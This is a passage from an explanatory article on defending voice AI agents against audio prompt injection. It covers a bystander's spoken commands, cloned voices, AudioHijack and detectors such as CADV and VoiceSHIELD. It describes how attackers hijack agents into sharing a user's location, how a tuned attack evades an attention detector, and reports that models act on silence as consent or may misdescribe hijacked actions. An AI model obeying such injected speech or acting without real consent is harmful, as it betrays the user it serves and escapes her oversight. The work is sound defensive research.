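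Two friends chatting at the next table can set off all three tests, because they make a second sound, their voices differ from the customer's and their words mean something. CADV detects that somebody else is speaking but doesn't test whether that person is addressing the phone. It works best at stations and in parks, but the benchmark's designers expect semantic-confusion attacks in restaurants and cafés.

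At the cafeteria's false-alarm rate, a customer who makes ten requests has a 78 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms are independent. If an attacker is again active during one request in a thousand, only about 1 alarm in 140 would be real, even if CADV caught every attack, so she has little reason to take an alarm seriously.

Liu and colleagues suggest that in such places the agent should ask the user whether she made the request, though they concede that this also has a drawback.

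Another way to reduce false alarms is to detect whether speech is meant for a device. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, a 2026 survey of security risks in audio agents, describes software that distinguishes requests to a device from side conversations and is light enough to run on the device. Alone, it would do little against the attack, because the attacker is talking to the phone. Combined with CADV, it could prevent false alarms from friends talking at the next table while still flagging the attacker. According to the survey, defences that link a voice to its owner's authority and to the actions it may trigger are still limited.

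### Cloned and replayed voices

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CADV is less reliable if the attacker replays a recording of the user or clones her voice well. The two voice vectors are then similar, so the speaker test doesn't detect a mismatch and CADV accepts the command whatever its language.

Voice cloning is no longer unusual, and Xiong and colleagues cloned 96 voices for their benchmark from a public collection of recordings. To clone a particular customer's voice, an attacker would need a recording of her, which makes the attack harder to carry out on strangers in a café. The customer might also notice if she heard a voice like her own speaking Portuguese.

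CADV compares two voices within one recording, so it has nothing to compare when the attacker's voice is the only one. An attacker could exploit this by waiting until the user has stopped talking, if the agent is still listening.

Researchers have proposed making voices harder to clone, marking synthetic speech so that software can recognise it, and checking that a sound comes from a living person. A mark helps only if the attacker's software adds one. A liveness check should block commands from the loudspeaker in the café, whether they are in fast speech, dialect or Portuguese. But it could shut out people who can't speak and use a speech-generating device.

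### Warnings in the prompt

Liu and colleagues compared CADV with two defences that leave the audio unchanged and add instructions to the model's prompt. Both reduced attack success somewhat, and CADV reduced it further. They ran this comparison on only one model, Qwen3-Omni-Flash, and showed the results in a chart without giving the figures in the text.

Warning the model to obey only its user doesn't help it identify which of two overlapping voices is the user's.

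Chen and colleagues tested several defences against AudioHijack, their method of hiding instructions in recordings. They warned one model, Voxtral-Mini, about injected instructions and showed it one normal and one hijacked exchange as examples. For most kinds of misbehaviour, the attack's success rate fell by less than seven percentage points.

Chen and colleagues also had the model check whether its own response matched the user's instruction. The check caught 28 per cent of attacks and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of harmless exchanges. It worked better on openly malicious responses than on ones that merely refused to help, so it might catch more than 28 per cent of attacks that make an agent share a location when its user wanted a route. But the user's instruction in this test was separate from the tampered recording, whereas in the café the model would first have to work out whose instruction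 to check its response against.

Their best detector examined the model's attention weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each part of the input influences the next word. Hidden instructions drew attention away from the user's request and towards the recording. The detector caught 93 per cent of attacks, and 98 per cent of its alarms were correct. When the researchers adjusted the attack to draw less attention and avoid detection, these figures fell to 69 and 90 per cent, while the attack's success rate fell by at most ten percentage points.

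AudioHijack hides its instructions in computed changes to the sound that resemble a room's echo. Chen and colleagues did not test fast, dialect or foreign speech. One of their other detectors relied on computed changes being fragile, but a clearly spoken Portuguese sentence is not fragile. The attention detector needs the request and the recording as separate inputs, so it would not work in the café without source separation.

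*SpeechJBB* (2026) tested a defensive prompt on speech that switches between English, German, Spanish, French and Italian. The attackers were the users themselves, trying to get past the models' refusals. The prompt, which made the models verify the speaker's intent, made them modestly better at resisting harmful requests but worse at handling harmless ones. People who mix languages in everyday speech would therefore get worse service.

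### Classifiers for malicious speech

A filter can also look for commands that are dangerous in themselves. Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, describe one built by the company Emvo on a small version of Whisper. Their classifier works directly on the vectors from Whisper's audio encoder and doesn't have to wait for a transcript. It averages the vectors over the whole recording,

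h = (1/T) × (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T),

where e₁ to e_T are the vectors for successive moments of sound. A small network then turns h into a probability that the speech is malicious.

On 947 test clips, the classifier caught 293 of 300 malicious ones and wrongly flagged 1 of 647 safe ones, an accuracy of 99.16 per cent. The speech was all in English, recorded by voice actors in a studio. Ranjan and colleagues say that the classifier will not work reliably in other languages. They did not document the speakers' accents, and they report no tests on accelerated speech or regional dialect. The result therefore doesn't show that the classifier can stop a semantic-confusion attack.

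Four of the seven missed clips had significant background noise, such as that of a restaurant. The one false alarm was a clip of a speaker with a non-native accent whose speech overlapped with someone else's. A phone would pick up similar audio from many café customers. One clip is too few to establish an error rate, but if only ten of the safe clips had been like it, the false-alarm rate for such speakers would have been 10 per cent, against 0.15 per cent overall.

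Averaging is also a poor fit for an injected command. A command that takes up a quarter of the recording contributes only a quarter of the vectors in the average. Ranjan and colleagues chose averaging because it reduces the influence of brief events and emphasises whatever lasts throughout the utterance.

An ordinary transcript filter can miss disguised speech. In *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, a moderation service judged the transcripts of sped-up clips harmless, but the target model still obeyed the clips. Translation could help with foreign speech if the recogniser gets the words right.

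Even an accurate transcript can't show whether the owner or an attacker asked to share a location, so a transcript filter strict enough to block the attacker's request would also block the owner's.

### Limits on language, dialect and speed

If the customer's agent accepted only English, a Portuguese command would not work on it. In the formula M × (1 − H), this limit reduces M to zero for every language she doesn't know. But the agent has to identify the language correctly, and she has to tell it every language she speaks.

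*Are you speaking my languages?* (Kim, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, studies part of this problem for a different reason, which is that recognisers sometimes transcribe speech in the wrong language. The researchers gave a version of Gemini different instructions about which languages to expect. A strict instruction told it to transcribe the speech in the named language, and a softer one said that the speech might mix that language with others. The table shows how often the transcript of a one-word utterance contained characters from an unexpected script.

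| Instruction | English, right language named | English, wrong language named | Korean, right language named | Korean, wrong language named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1.7% | 22.5% | 0.0% | 6.5% |
| Soft | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 3.3% |

The strict instruction was slightly better for English and no better for Korean when the language was right, but it produced many more errors when the language was wrong. These errors affect people whose settings don't match the way they talk. Kim and colleagues give the example of a user with English-only settings who naturally switches into Hindi, and also mention travellers and language learners. Such users are common enough that the researchers could draw on about 10,000 anonymised queries that mixed English with another language.

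Neither instruction reliably blocks speech in other languages. A recogniser set to English may still transcribe a Portuguese command, or translate it into English, which hides that the command was foreign. A developer who wants to block Portuguese needs a separate step that identifies the language and discards the speech.

Short commands make it harder to identify the language. The word "ja" exists in more than ten languages. Scripts are easier to tell apart than languages, but 22 of the 24 official languages of the European Union use the Latin alphabet. A script check would detect Korean in an English speaker's transcript more reliably than Portuguese.

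Having the model name the language before transcribing did not solve the problem either. When Kim and colleagues trained a model to do this and then gave it no hint about the language, its word error rate on Hindi was 29.1 per cent, compared with 11.4 per cent for the original model. Only a tenth of its training examples had come without a hint, so training it on more of them might lower the error rate.

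A bilingual household can tell the agent to accept two languages, say English and Mandarin. An attack in either language can then target anyone who knows only the other, such as a grandmother who knows only Mandarin or a babysitter who knows only English. Separate language settings for each person would prevent this, but the agent would have to recognise who is using it.

Limits on dialect would be harder to set and harsher on users. A developer could make an agent in Beijing ignore Cantonese, but someone who has moved there from Guangzhou may speak it every day. There is no clear point between a regional accent and a full dialect at which the agent should start refusing speech, and recognisers already make more errors on many dialects. A strict limit would probably block some people who are speaking the standard language with a regional accent. Second-language users face a similar risk if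 software mistakes their accent for another language.

A speed limit seems to burden legitimate users much less, because people can't talk as fast as software can play a recording. The Scottish voice artist in Valentini-Botinhao and colleagues' experiments read at up to 8.1 syllables a second, and her normal reading reached 9.3 when played at double speed. A limit of nine syllables a second would have accepted her fastest reading and kept an attacker to speeds that attentive native speakers can follow.

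One speaker is too few to set a speech-speed limit for everybody. Some languages are spoken at more syllables per second than English, and some speech disorders make people talk in rapid bursts. The limit would protect second-language listeners less, since they lose track of speech at lower speeds, and a busy customer may miss a command at any speed. The software also has to measure the attacker's speed separately from the user's, which again raises the problem of source separation.

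### Recognising the owner's voice

With a stored sample of the customer's voice, the software could identify which of the two separated tracks is hers, keep it and drop the other, so a conversation at the next table need not cause an alarm. *Homebot* (2026), a household agent, has a similar optional feature that turns part of a request into a voice vector and compares it with samples from family members. This provides only a lightweight signal of who is speaking.

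Audio-language models don't reliably make this distinction themselves. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a user starts to ask GPT-4o-audio about a baseball team, and another person interrupts to say hold on while they check whether the nickname fits only one team. The model tells them to go ahead and check. It also replies to the interruption when the user speaks both parts.

*Voice Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that neither identifying a speaker nor verifying a claimed identity establishes what that person is authorised to do. A child may be a recognised member of the household and still have no right to switch off the burglar alarm.

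Xiong and colleagues tested voice agents on requests for an action that someone other than the requester controlled. The agent had to act only if that person had approved. The best system, GPT Realtime 2.1, handled 86.5 per cent of the English cases correctly, while Qwen2.5-Omni managed 30.2 per cent. Gemma 4-12B improved from 42.7 to 84.4 per cent when the researchers replaced the audio with a transcript that labelled each speaker. But even with perfect labels, the two Gemini models failed 10 to 22 per cent of cases in this test and a related one on confidential information. It would be safer for a fixed rule outside the model to decide who may authorise what.

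A voice-matching threshold strict enough to keep strangers out will sometimes also reject the owner, perhaps because she has a cold. People whose speech varies from day to day because of illness could be rejected more often. Someone who uses a speech-generating device may share its voice with everyone else who has the same model. CADV's results came from synthetic speech and VoiceSHIELD's from voice actors, so neither set shows how such speakers would fare.

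### Telling the user what the agent is about to do

All the defences so far try to keep the command from reaching the agent or get the model to reject it. Another approach is to help the user understand the command. Before sharing the customer's location, the phone could ask her in English, "Share your live location with this number?" The question would be the same whether the attacker spoke fast or used Cantonese or Portuguese, because the tool call has the same form. The phone also wouldn't have to refuse any language or accent.

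The agents in Liu and colleagues' examples described their actions only after taking them, so the developer needs to put the description first. Deterministic code should also generate the description from the tool call, since a model that has followed an attacker's instruction might describe the action misleadingly.

Read-back is less useful for agents that work by tapping the screen. Zou and colleagues describe an attack in which a malicious application shows the Doubao assistant a fake warning about a slow connection. The assistant taps "Refresh", which sets off a hidden action. A user who had to approve the tap would see only the word "Refresh".

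The phone could also show a transcript translated into the user's language. The customer might then spot a sentence that she never said, even if she hadn't noticed the second voice. However, a recogniser may mistranscribe a command that an end-to-end model still follows. She needs to know the planned action, so a transcript is better as a supplement to read-back than as a replacement.

The user should answer a permission request with a tap rather than aloud. *Homebot* starts listening again after it asks a question, and an agent that did the same after asking for permission would let the attacker play a "yes" through a loudspeaker.

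If nobody answers, the agent should do nothing, but Xiong and colleagues found that open-weight models often treat silence as consent. These models went ahead in 28.6 per cent of cases where the person in charge had expressed no view.

### Confirmation in practice

The products and models researchers have tested handle consequential actions differently. Voxtral-Mini often asked for confirmation before sending an email, so Chen and colleagues' attack on the calendar and email tools succeeded only 59 per cent of the time against it, compared with 83 and 95 per cent against two other models. But this was the model's own behaviour, and it was inconsistent. Liu and colleagues describe no confirmation step in their ultrasound attack on the Doubao phone. These two cases are too few to show what most vendors do today.

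Asking about everything would soon wear users out. Somebody who approves hundreds of harmless requests for each malicious one may start tapping "yes" without reading, a habit known as confirmation fatigue. If an agent follows a share e of injected commands and the user rejects a share a of those she is asked about, the share that still succeeds is

e × (1 − a).

An attentive user without CADV could be safer than a tired user with it. For foreign speech, e is about 72 per cent without CADV, and a user who rejects nine in ten would reduce that to 7 per cent. With CADV, e is 29 per cent, but a user who rejects only half would still let through nearly 15 per cent. These values of a are hypothetical, because none of the defence tests described here had people answer confirmation requests.

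An agent can interrupt its user less often by asking for confirmation only before actions that could do serious harm. Speech alone could be enough to check the weather or change the temperature, while sharing a location, disabling an alarm or forwarding messages would require a tap.

CADV could reduce this further if the agent asked only when CADV raised an alarm. With its 14 per cent false-alarm rate in the cafeteria, only about 1.4 per cent of requests would then lead to an unnecessary question. But the agent would not ask about the foreign-language commands that CADV misses, so it should always ask before the most harmful actions.

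Zou and colleagues proposed Aura, a design with limited authority, to replace agents that operate a phone through its screen. Separate agents work inside each application with narrow permissions, and a central component intercepts critical actions. In tests of high-risk tasks, attacks succeeded 4.4 per cent of the time, compared with at least 40 per cent for the Doubao assistant. Aura also completed 94.3 per cent of the low-risk tasks, compared with about 75 per cent for Doubao, so the limits did not make it less useful. The tests involved no speech, though, and application makers would have to support the new design.

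The tap is a barrier for some of the people who most need a voice agent. A blind user can hear the question through an earphone and press a button, but someone who can't use their hands may have no safe way to answer. That person could approve certain actions in advance, such as messages to a few named contacts, but the agent would then be unable to do anything else by voice alone.
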